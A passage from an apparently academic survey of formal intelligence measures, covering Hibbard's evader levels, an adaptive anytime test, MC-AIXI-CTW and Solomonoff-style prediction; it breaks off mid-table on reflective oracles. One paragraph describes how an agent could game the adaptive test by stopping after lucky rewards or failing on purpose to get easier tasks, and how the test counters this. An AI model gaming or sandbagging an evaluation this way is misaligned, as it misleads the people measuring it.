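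In an earlier paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard had suggested why the weights seem wrong. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, such as the rule behind an agent's observations, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. Hibbard saw that giving long programs more weight could not fully solve the problem. The class is infinite and the total weight is finite, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. A ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't use a weighted sum.

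### The predictor and the evader

Hibbard's ranking uses the game of matching pennies. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins otherwise. The predictor is the agent under test, and the evader is its environment. Both are deterministic programs that can respond to everything the other has done so far. The predictor passes the test against an evader if it wins every round after some point.

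Evaders become harder to predict as they get more computing time. Let $t_e(n)$ be the number of steps that the evader $e$ takes in round $n$, and let $f$ be a computable, increasing time limit. The evaders within this limit are

$$E_f := \{\,e : t_e(n) < f(n) \text{ for all large enough } n\,\}$$

For every such limit $f$, some computable predictor passes every evader in $E_f$. In round $n$, this predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $f(n)$ steps each, much like Legg's predictor for fast sequences. Conversely, for every limit, some evader learns to escape all predictors that stay within it.

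Hibbard numbers the levels using a list of the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can calculate using arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. They include every polynomial and every tower of exponentials of a fixed height. The time limit at level $m$ is the largest of the first $m$ functions on the list. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes every evader, or 0 if it fails level 1.

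Hibbard suggests starting the list with a hundred constants, followed by a hundred multiples of the round number. An evader at level 50 then takes fewer than 50 steps per round, and one at level 150 takes fewer than $50n$ steps in round $n$, once $n$ is large.

This ranking has no highest program. If an agent's running time is primitive recursive, its level is finite, because some evader on the list has time to simulate it and output the opposite bit. But for every level, some such agent reaches it. Computing power therefore limits an agent's level, and Hibbard accepts computing power as an important component of intelligence.

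### Evaders with a fixed number of states

Hibbard gives a second version for a finite world, citing an estimate that the universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits. Its predictors and evaders are finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its next state and output depend only on its current state and latest input. Level $m$ contains every evader with at most $m$ states.

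Only four evaders have a single state. One always chooses 0 and another always chooses 1. A third repeats the predictor's previous guess, and the last chooses the opposite of that guess.

A predictor can pass level $m$ by elimination:

1. List every evader with at most $m$ states.
2. Simulate each of them on the guesses made so far.
3. Predict the next bit of the first evader on the list that still fits.
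4. Cross out every evader whose bit turns out to be wrong, and return to step 2.

Each mistake removes at least one evader from a finite list, so the mistakes must stop. The method is practical only at the lowest levels, because $m$ states can be connected in $(2m)^{2m}$ ways. This is 46,656 for three states and about $10^{26}$ for ten.

For finite-state agents, Hibbard also records the round $t$ after which the agent makes no more mistakes against any evader at its level. Of two agents at the same level, the one with the smaller $t$ is more intelligent.

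### Two agents that the score and the levels rank differently

The score and the levels can rank two agents in opposite orders. The copier guesses 0 in the first round and then repeats the evader's previous bit. The slow learner guesses 0 for a thousand rounds while it eliminates three-state evaders from its list, and only then uses the list to predict.

If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and perfect play earns a total of 1, the agents earn the following against the one-state evaders.

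| Evader | Copier | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always chooses 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Repeats the agent's previous guess | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chooses the opposite of the agent's previous guess | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Suppose that the reference machine splits 90% of the total weight equally among these evaders. (The figure is invented, but it fits how much weight simple environments get.) The copier averages 0.87 against them, so its Legg-Hutter score is at least 0.78. The slow learner averages 0.50, so its score is at most 0.55, even if it earns full reward in every other environment.

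The levels reverse this order. The copier never stops losing every other round to the last evader, so it fails level 1 and its intelligence is 0. The slow learner eventually passes every evader with up to three states, so its intelligence is at least 3.

The copier is the better choice for a hundred rounds against these evaders, but the slow learner is better for a million. An agent at a higher level eventually masters the easier evaders too. If both agents meet only evaders from levels that the stronger one has passed, the weaker one can score higher only by earning more reward early on. Hibbard's levels ignore early rewards and partial success. The copier has the same level as a program that always guesses 0, although it does much better. Hibbard suggests that a later version could let agents pass by correctly predicting a fixed share of rounds, above one half.

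### Levels as growth rates

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, separate two ideas in the original definition. One is to measure a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The other is to measure that growth against a particular list of primitive recursive functions, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They also correct a small error by using an evader's longest running time over all possible guesses by the predictor, since the running time can depend on those guesses.

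Programmers usually describe growth with big-O notation. A running time is $O(n^2)$ if it is eventually at most some constant times $n^2$. Alexander and Hibbard place a predictor in the class $O(f(n))$ if it passes every evader whose running time is $O(f(n))$. A predictor in $O(n^3)$ is then also in $O(n^2)$ and $O(n)$, and it may have no single best class. For example, a predictor might pass every evader whose running time grows like a power of $n$. $2^n$ eventually exceeds all these powers, but so do $1.5^n$ and $1.1^n$, and no function is the smallest that does. Alexander and Hibbard therefore call the result a taxonomy rather than a measure.

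Some pairs of agents cannot be ranked on such a scale. For example, one time limit might be low in even rounds and enormous in odd rounds, while another has the opposite pattern, so neither stays above the other. If the high values are large enough, an evader within either limit has time, in every second round, to simulate a predictor built for the other limit and choose the opposite bit. Each predictor then passes a set of evaders that the other fails, so neither ranks higher.

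To get a single level for each agent, Alexander and Hibbard use ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is $\omega$. In one of their scales, $\omega$ stands for the growth rate $n$, $\omega^2$ for $n^2$ and $\omega^\omega$ for $n^n$. Every set of ordinals on the scale has a smallest upper bound, which gives the agent's level. But predictors with different abilities can have the same level. A predictor that passes all polynomial-time evaders but fails some that take $2^n$ steps has level $\omega^\omega$. So does one that passes those as well but fails some evader that takes fewer than $n^n$ steps.

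Alexander and Hibbard also prove that real numbers cannot properly measure growth rates. Suppose each function were assigned a real number, with faster growth always getting a larger number and no upper limit on the numbers. Then there would be functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ with numbers above $1, 2, 3, \ldots$. The function $g(n) = f_1(n) + \cdots + f_n(n)$ eventually exceeds each of them, so its number would have to be larger than every whole number, which no real number is. They think real numbers could also fail to measure intelligence in general, if some agent is more intelligent than every member of an infinite sequence in which each agent is significantly more intelligent than the last.

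The Legg-Hutter score does not conflict with this theorem, because it has an upper limit of 1. That limit also means that the gains in an endless series of agents with rising scores must shrink towards zero. The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe can rank agents, but a small gap near the top may separate agents with very different abilities.

An agent's level is no easier to calculate than its Legg-Hutter score. Alexander and Hibbard show that no program can always determine which of two predictors has the higher level. For example, a predictor might guess 1 in every round until some other program halts, and from then on play like a high-level predictor. This predictor has a high level only if the other program halts, and no general method can determine whether a program will halt.

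The levels also measure only one skill. Alexander and Hibbard propose measuring a general AI by ordering it to play the predictor, but they admit that it might be poor at this game and otherwise very intelligent. They compare this with ordering it to play chess and using its chess rating. They find the prediction game more interesting partly because it has no upper limit. For any predictor, it is easy to build another that passes the same evaders and at least one more.

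### If all finite environments count equally

Another way to stop easy environments from dominating the score would be to give all environments equal weight, which is possible only if there are finitely many. Hibbard proved in 2008 that, under certain conditions, equal weighting gives every agent the same score.

The environments are finite-state machines that give a reward for each combination of state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight and the same weighting of early and late rewards. It is essential that an environment never returns to an earlier state. Every agent's score then equals the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half, even one that always presses the same button.

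The proof pairs environments that are identical except for one reward. For example, one gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in state 7, and the other gives 0. An agent has the same experiences in both until it reaches state 7, so it is equally likely to press left there in both. The average reward for that press across the pair is therefore one half. The difference cannot help or harm the agent later, because the agent never returns to state 7. The same argument applies to every state and action.

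A small example shows why the condition matters. Suppose an environment has one state and two buttons, and each button has a fixed reward of either 0 or 1, so there are four possible environments. Over two rounds, an agent that always presses left averages 0.5 per round across the four. An agent that presses left first, then switches to right only if left gave 0, averages 0.625. It does better because the state repeats, so it can use what it learned in the first round.

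Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition because, by the second law of thermodynamics, it never returns to exactly the same state. People learn anyway, because new situations resemble old ones. If all environments have equal weight, however, an environment's past provides no information about its future. A useful score must therefore give more weight to environments with regularities, and weighting by program length does this. The result does not affect Hibbard's own finite-state levels, because a finite-state evader that plays forever must repeat its states.

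But program length depends on the reference machine. For any chosen environment, Hibbard constructs a machine in the same paper on which that environment has the one-bit program "1", while the programs for all others start with a long row of zeros. An agent's score is then half of what it earns in the chosen environment, plus a small remainder from all the others. With eleven zeros, that remainder is less than 0.001. If the chosen environment were chess, Deep Blue could score almost one half even though it can only play chess.

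### An adaptive test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted what they call an anytime test, which an examiner could give to a person, an animal or a machine and stop at any time. They chose to adapt the difficulty to the agent instead of deciding in advance how much weight to give easy and hard environments.

A variant of Levin's Kt makes the complexity of an environment computable by counting the environment's longest response time over a fixed number of cycles instead of its total running time.

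Environments with low complexity are always easy, but those with high complexity can be easy too. For example, an environment might behave in a complicated way only after one particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons. An agent that pressed at random would have about one chance in a million of finding that sequence, so the environment would almost always look simple.

Two further conditions exclude environments that would not reveal much about an agent:

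- **The agent's actions must always matter.** At every point, some choice of actions within a fixed number of cycles must lead to a different total reward from some other choice. Mistakes can still be permanent, but no state may make all further effort pointless. Ordinary draughts fails this condition, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. An examiner could fix this by giving more credit for losing in 45 moves than in 25.
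- **Random behaviour must earn nothing on average.** Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.

This class is wider than the ergodic environments, where an agent can always undo its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider ergodicity too strong a requirement, because mistakes in many real environments can't be undone.

The test itself is a short loop:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
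2. Choose a new environment at or just below the current complexity. If there is none left, raise the complexity by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and calculate its average reward $r$.
4. Multiply the complexity by $1 + r/2$ and the time limit by 1.5, and return to step 2.

The score is the average of $r$ over all the environments so far. An agent that earns 0.5 in an environment of complexity 8 moves up to complexity 10, and one that earns −0.5 moves down to 6.

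When a test runs in physical time, an agent could cheat by acting at random until its average happened to be positive, and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore reduce the number of rewards that count in proportion to the time since the last action. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the available time and then stops, only its first five rewards count. An agent could also fail on purpose to get easier environments, but because the complexity falls in proportion to the negative reward, the agent loses part of its score, though not all of it. For example, an agent that earns 1 and then −2/3 returns to its starting complexity with an average of 1/6. It can't repeat this indefinitely, because the test never repeats an environment.

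Starting at a microsecond makes the test suitable for very fast agents but puts people at a disadvantage. A twenty-minute test would include about 50 environments, and the first 35 would each last less than a second. Someone who needed a second per move would score 0 in those 35 and average only about 0.3 overall, even with perfect play in the rest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define a version that counts moves instead of seconds, and recommend using both to distinguish a slow agent from an unintelligent one.

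A more serious problem is that the final score is the average reward, not the complexity that the agent reached. If one agent stops earning rewards at complexity 10 and another at 1,000, each would hover around its own limit, and their averages over a long test could be much the same. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect rewards to stay above zero, because complex environments also contain simple patterns that an intelligent agent can use. They acknowledge that this still needs to be confirmed for their measure of complexity.

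### Trials with people and a learning program

Researchers from the same project implemented simplified versions of the test in 2011. Their environments consist of a few connected cells. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move between the cells in a repeating pattern and leave positive and negative rewards. The agent can see where everything is, but at first it does not know which object is which.

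*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with three simple agents over 10,000 steps per environment. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Of the simple agents, one moved at random, another moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and the third, the "oracle", could see where Good would go next.

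In one eight-cell environment, the random agent averaged about 0, the follower a little under 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Across 300 environments with three, six or nine cells, greater complexity clearly lowered Q-learning's rewards but hardly affected the other agents'. This is some evidence that the complexity measure reflects how hard an environment is to learn, since Q-learning was the only agent that had to learn.

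Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) reported a less encouraging trial with people in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They recruited 20 doctoral students and university staff aged 20 to 50. Each person completed seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, making 350 moves in about 20 minutes. A Q-learning agent did the same exercises. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil.

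| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments, and those correlations were significant. Twenty people are too few to establish that the two were equally good, but there was no sign of the large human advantage one would expect. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

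Several features of the design favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best. Good and Evil followed fixed patterns and never reacted to the agent. Even with nine cells, there are only 648 ways to place the agent, Good and Evil, which suits a program that works from a table. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, the researchers later added that the exercises were independent, so people could not use what they learned in one to do better in the next.

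The trial is only weak evidence against the anytime test, because this version did not adapt its difficulty or account for speed. It is better evidence against testing general intelligence with a small, convenient class of environments. The simplifications made the test feasible and its complexity easy to estimate, but they also removed much of what people are good at.

### Weighting environments by relevance

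Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the weights were at fault. They argued that weighting environments by simplicity makes rich interaction very unlikely, even in highly complex environments. They wanted more weight on environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and interact with other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, then studied learning programs that cooperate and compete with agents of different intelligence.

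A broader proposal is to weight environments by their relevance to the real world. This approach is associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a 2010 paper, *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. Hibbard reports that Goertzel also defines a measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", that adjusts for the computing resources an agent uses. Hibbard finds this interesting but also sees a use for measuring what an agent can do regardless of how much computing it uses.

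In a 2008 paper, Hibbard similarly proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language for numerical work, with minimum and maximum program lengths. Short programs that combine arithmetic with simple conditions usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world often does, so an agent can learn from cases that are similar but not identical. The minimum length prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score.

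The objection to all such weightings is that someone has to judge what matters. A test that gives more weight to arithmetic, physical objects or social life favours agents that are good at those things. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concede that "any single choice implies a certain bias". The Legg-Hutter score also has such a bias, because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Equal weights don't solve the problem, since under Hibbard's conditions they give all agents the same score. An explicit weighting by relevance at least lets critics see the judgement and dispute it, but an agent with a high score may still fail in environments that the designers considered irrelevant.

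## Working programs built on small environment classes

The best-known program derived from AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a reduced version of Pacman without being told the rules. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built it by replacing the two parts of AIXI that no computer can carry out. They used context tree weighting, a method from data compression, in place of the universal mixture, and Monte Carlo tree search, a method from computer Go, in place of exact planning. Replacing the mixture also severely restricts the environment class.

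### Averaging over context trees

The program turns its history into a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the bits just before it. For example, it might use one estimate if the last bit was a 1 but, if it was a 0, look at the bit before that to choose between two other estimates. Such a rule forms a tree that branches further back in time only where the extra memory helps. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in the same context, the estimated probability that the next bit is a one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three zeros and seven ones give 0.68.

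Since the right tree is unknown, the program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, and every bit needed to describe a tree's shape halves its weight. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5, and MC-AIXI-CTW uses depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting calculates this average exactly without listing the trees, using one formula for each context $n$ below the maximum depth:

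$$P_n = \tfrac12\, C_n + \tfrac12\, P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $C_n$ is the probability that simple counting gives to all the bits that have followed context $n$, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the averages for the two contexts that look one bit further back. The formula gives equal weight to stopping at $n$ and to looking further. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ equals $C_n$, and for the empty context, $P_n$ is the average over all trees. A new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent history (97 of them at depth 96), so the program doesn't slow down as its history grows.

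For an agent, the program adds the bits of each action to the context but does not predict them. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept.

This class is essentially Carnap's class of laws of finite span, with a limit on the span. In Pacman one cycle is 26 bits, so a tree 96 bits deep covers less than four moves. If the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the total expected squared error of the agent's predictions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles. Veness and colleagues also argue, not quite rigorously by their own account, that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if it can recover from every mistake.

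### Planning by sampled futures

To choose an action, the program simulates possible futures, using its mixture as the model of the world:

1. From the present history $h$, pick an action that has looked good so far or that the search has seldom tried.
2. Draw a percept from the mixture and continue as if it had occurred.
3. On reaching a history that is new to the search, add it to the search tree and fill in the remaining cycles with random actions.
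4. Update the average reward of every history along the way, undo the changes to the mixture, and start again.

In the first step, the search picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward found so far, $m$ is the number of cycles left to plan, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $T$ counts visits, so the second term is large for neglected actions, and $C$ sets how much that matters. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to those of exact planning over the same number of cycles.

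MC-AIXI-CTW plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, and the benefit of gathering information often comes later than that. AIXI would explore to get such information, but the program needs a separate rule that makes it act at random, often at first and less often later.

### Eight small games and Pacman

The table gives the resources the program needed to play at or near the optimum, and what it then earned.

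| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
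| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives -1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safer gives -6.5 on average, but after two listens that agree, it gives about 6.7. The agent has to learn this from experience, including that listening helps.

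The poker game uses three cards, and the agent's score matches the best possible average against a perfect opponent, 1/18. In noughts and crosses, the opponent moved at random and a win scored 2 points, so an average of 0.60 per move is consistent with an agent that wins almost every game in little more than three moves. The agent had half a million moves of practice, which is a lot for that result.

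Veness and colleagues compared the program with two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. It matched or beat U-Tree on all eight games and Active-LZ on seven. Active-LZ was too slow to run on the eighth, noughts and crosses. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compares only the immediate actions and plays randomly after each. This did about as well in most of the games, where learning a good model mattered more than deep planning. But in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

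Pacman was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states, and the agent could only see walls, food and ghosts in its direct line of sight and smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors, as might be expected of an agent that remembered less than four moves and planned only four ahead. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound.

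### AIXI in a maze

Later experiments kept the tree search but used different environment classes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested several universal agents in a 10 × 10 maze. One unmarked tile gave a reward of 100 in three quarters of the cycles an agent spent on it. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and bumping into a wall carried a penalty of 10. The agents could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls.

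Aslanides and colleagues could not use a mixture over all mazes, because even a 6 × 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 69 billion layouts. They tried two classes instead. In the smaller one, the agent knew the map but not the location of the reward, which left at most 100 hypotheses. In the larger one, the agent also had to learn the map, and it kept an independent estimate for each tile.

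AIXI earned more reward with the larger environment class. It had more to learn, so it explored more and was less likely to settle in a poor spot. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a smaller class containing the true environment is always better, because these agents planned just six cycles ahead, and knowing the map should not reduce an ideal planner's reward.

The short horizon also made Thompson sampling do worse than AIXI in the maze, despite having a guarantee of eventual good performance that AIXI lacks. Thompson sampling acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time. If it drew one with the reward more than six steps away, beyond the planner's horizon, it did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move and a horizon of ten.

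The prior also affected performance. When the reward tile always gave a reward, an agent that acted on the first hypothesis in its list that still fitted its observations did much better than AIXI with equal prior weights. The list happened to begin with hypotheses that put the reward tile near the starting point, so the agent searched there first.

### Sampling the Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also tested the same program using an estimate of the Legg-Hutter score. They generated environment programs at random, one symbol at a time, and averaged an agent's reward over them. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the average needs no separate weighting. This method also avoids having to find the shortest program for an environment, which is the incomputable part of the original definition.

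Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine and added an instruction for random symbols. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scored zero on average. They discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within the limit.

With 100,000 cycles per environment, the ranking from worst to best was:

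1. an agent that acted at random;
2. Freq, which tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations;
3. basic Q-learning;
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions;
5. HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate;
6. MC-AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI did worse relative to them because it learns slowly. More search consistently raised its score. Deepening the context tree beyond about eight bits stopped helping, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

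When Legg and Veness raised the limit on computing steps, the scores did not measurably change. This is some of the most direct evidence that a test can leave out slow environments with little effect on its results. But random programs seldom do anything interesting with a long running time, and none of the agents tested could have mastered the programs that do.

How much the ranking depends on the reference machine is harder to settle. The ranking was much the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and with the reward and observation in reverse order. But these are all minor variations of one machine, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. They expect a machine resembling Lisp to give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour logical rules. Legg and Hutter had already warned that changing the machine can alter agents' relative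 scores.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

Random programs can also serve as training data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran programs in a variant of BF and trained neural networks to predict the next symbol of the output. They limited the programs to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this approach would work in an ideal case. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on samples from a mixture is the mixture itself. So if a network could represent the mixture over these programs, and training found it, the network would predict as the mixture does. Raising the limits without end would then lead to Solomonoff's ideal. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Any network trained in practice is also computable, so Putnam's argument still applies to it.

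A second theorem, more useful in practice, allows a soft restriction. Under mild conditions, a designer can make some programs more likely than others without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. Doing this in the paper's programming language produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

A large transformer (the type of network behind language models) matched context tree weighting on sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, where context tree weighting is optimal. Larger networks did better on the random programs, and all the networks had a loss below an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. This does not show how close they came to the ideal, because the bound is loose and the ideal predictor's loss cannot be computed. Training on random programs also made transformers slightly more accurate on tasks such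 as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, whereas a universal predictor should improve with more data.

### Language models as universal predictors

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest, as an analogy, that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign of rough universal prediction. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues develop this analogy in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) into a broader argument that predicting the next word across huge and varied data amounts to compression by approximate Bayesian inference. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposite view.

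In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) try to prove a formal version of the analogy. They treat a trained model together with a compressed text as a program that prints the original text. Lower training loss shortens the compressed text, which gives a shorter program and a higher probability. But the program also includes the model, and 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would add 112 billion bits. Wan and Mei therefore build the weights into the reference machine, so they don't count toward the program's length.

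With that step, the theorem establishes very little. As Sterkenburg objected, any computable predictor approximates the ideal on some reference machine, and Wan and Mei build the machine around the predictor. Treating a model's knowledge as given is defensible when the claim is about how it predicts new text, but not when the claim is about the training that produced that knowledge. Wan and Mei also found that examples on which a model was less confident made better prompts for classifying messages and news, especially with smaller models. That result is useful whether or not Solomonoff's theory explains it.

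Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large models compress data very well, but worse than standard compression programs once the model's weights count toward the compressed size. They trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound to find sizes that could compete. These models could handle several kinds of data at once, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen.

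*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a stronger mathematical result, that a network which fits its data with the smallest suitably penalised weights achieves nearly the best possible compression as the tasks become infinitely complex. The theorem assumes that training finds the global optimum. No general algorithm can guarantee this, because such an algorithm would give a way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity.

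### Small average errors and large individual ones

Real training stops short of the optimum, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what this costs. Let $\eta$ be the extra log loss of an approximate predictor over the ideal mixture, in bits, averaged over data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over all environments by their weights, the extra squared error is at most $\eta \ln 2$. For a single environment $\mu$, however, the bound on the total error is of order

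$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

The exponential term is unavoidable. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and a deterministic environment has a weight of about one in a million and an opening that almost no other environment shares. After that opening, the predictor could guess the next 10,485 symbols at random, because each guess adds only about a millionth of a bit to the average loss. It would make about 5,200 mistakes, while the ideal predictor would make at most about 20.

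The exact mixture's guarantee for every environment comes from dominance, which an approximation that is good on average can lose. Changing the reference machine also loosens the bound more for an approximate predictor than for the exact one. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, the exact predictor's bound rises by an amount proportional to $c$, but the approximate predictor's bound also includes $4^c\eta$. For ten bits, that multiplies $\eta$ by about a million.

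Li and Teng propose training more on the tasks that matter. If a tenth of the training data comes from a chosen family of tasks, the guarantee for that family depends on that share, however rare the family was before. This favours reweighting environments rather than deleting them. It also helps explain how a model can do very well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly on an unusual task.

### Restriction or guidance

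One reading of this record is that the programs worked because their designers restricted the environment class and borrowed good engineering from outside the theory, such as context tree weighting and tree search. The games that MC-AIXI-CTW played well need only a short memory. This reading fits the argument that generality is not worthwhile, and the concession by Genewein and colleagues that the theory was not the main driver of modern AI.

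On the other reading, researchers used the ideal to decide which parts to approximate. Veness and colleagues started from AIXI's division into a mixture and a planner, and looked for a fast substitute for each. This division also makes it easy to add a second class of models, because a designer can average the two mixtures and leave the planner unchanged. Grau-Moya and colleagues took their training data directly from Solomonoff's definition. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI's design would suggest combining a large predictor with explicit planning, but say it is an open question how far today's agents already do this.

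The second reading correctly describes how these programs came about, but it doesn't show that the theory made them better. Someone who had never heard of AIXI could have combined the same two algorithms and got the same scores. The programs also give little support to the full class, because each ran with a hard limit on memory, running time or the form of its models. A more telling experiment would train one large language model on ordinary data plus random-program data and another on ordinary data alone, using equal compute. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed mixing the two kinds of data, but in their own experiments they trained small networks on artificial sequences.

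## Environments beyond the computable

Some theorists think AIXI's class of environments is too small, even though every working program uses a far smaller one. Their main example of a missing environment is one that contains another AIXI.

Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies, in which the first wins if their choices match and the second wins if they differ. Each agent's environment consists of the rules and the other agent. The rules are computable, but AIXI is not, so no program can compute the other agent's choice after every possible history. Each agent's true environment is therefore outside its model class and has zero weight.

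Dominance then guarantees nothing about how well they predict each other, and no theorem ensures that they succeed. Each might still predict the other well, for example if the other's choices happened to follow a simple pattern.

Using computable agents does not solve the problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of Alice, who predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates her. Alice's simulation has to include Bob's simulation of Alice, which includes another simulation of Bob, and so on forever. An agent usually needs more computing power than its environment, and two agents cannot each have more than the other.

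### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty before AIXI existed. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. Their theorem assumes that each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and that these beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

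The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this assumption can hold. The class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

Some small classes meet this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the game repeats forever and the class contains, for each round number $t$, the strategy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defects forever. The class also contains the strategy that starts defecting only if the other player does, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to defect from round 50 does best to defect from round 49, which is another strategy in the class. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever,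 so defecting is the best response.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks the property. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat can gain by cooperating again after a series of mutual defections, to restart cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

### What a reflective oracle answers

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) presents a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. It gives all programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015).

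A program can ask the oracle whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some fraction $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. The other program may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be correct even for programs whose behavior depends on those answers.

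This seems to lead to a paradox, because a program could query whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| How often the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Correct answer |
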